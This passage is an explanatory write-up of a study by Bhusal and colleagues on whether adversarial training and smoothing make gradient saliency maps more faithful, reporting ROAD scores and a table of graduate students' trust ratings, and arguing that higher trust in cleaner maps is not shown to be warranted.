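It is less clear whether the cleaner maps are also truer. Bhusal and colleagues used ROAD, the variant of the deletion test in which blurring a map tends to raise its score. For the plain gradient, adversarial training alone changed the score from 0.22 to 0.21 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10, and left it at 0.13 on ImageNette. Adding smoothing brought the scores to 0.23, 0.24 and 0.19. Only the ImageNette score clearly improved, and part of that gain could come from differences in how the networks react to missing pixels.

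A clean saliency map from an adversarially trained network can accurately show what that network depends on, but it doesn't show what a normally trained network depends on. The normal network's noisy map may be just as accurate. Someone who has to explain a model already in use therefore can't substitute a map from another model.

### What ratings of trust can show

Bhusal and colleagues also showed plain gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. Each student saw maps from all three kinds of network for 20 pictures, half from Fashion-MNIST and half from CIFAR-10, without knowing which network produced which map. The students rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One was that the explanation gave enough information to understand the decision, and the other was "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's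 classification."

| | Normal | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as easiest to understand | 15% | 27% | 58% |

The study is good evidence that people with some expertise prefer the cleaner maps. Most of the gain in trust came from adversarial training, and smoothing added only 0.06. Even the students' highest average rating was close to the middle of the scale.

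The ratings can't show that the students understood the networks better, because the study never tested this. Some students praised the smoothed maps for matching the object, which is a judgement of plausibility. They also trusted the smoothed networks most, although on both datasets these networks made about twice as many errors on normal pictures as the normal networks did. The smoothed networks resist attacks better, but the students couldn't see this from a map.

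Higher trust is an improvement only if people trust a network more when that trust is warranted. Researchers could test this by including wrong predictions and checking whether the maps help people spot them. They could also ask people which region the network's prediction depends on, then remove that region and run the network again.
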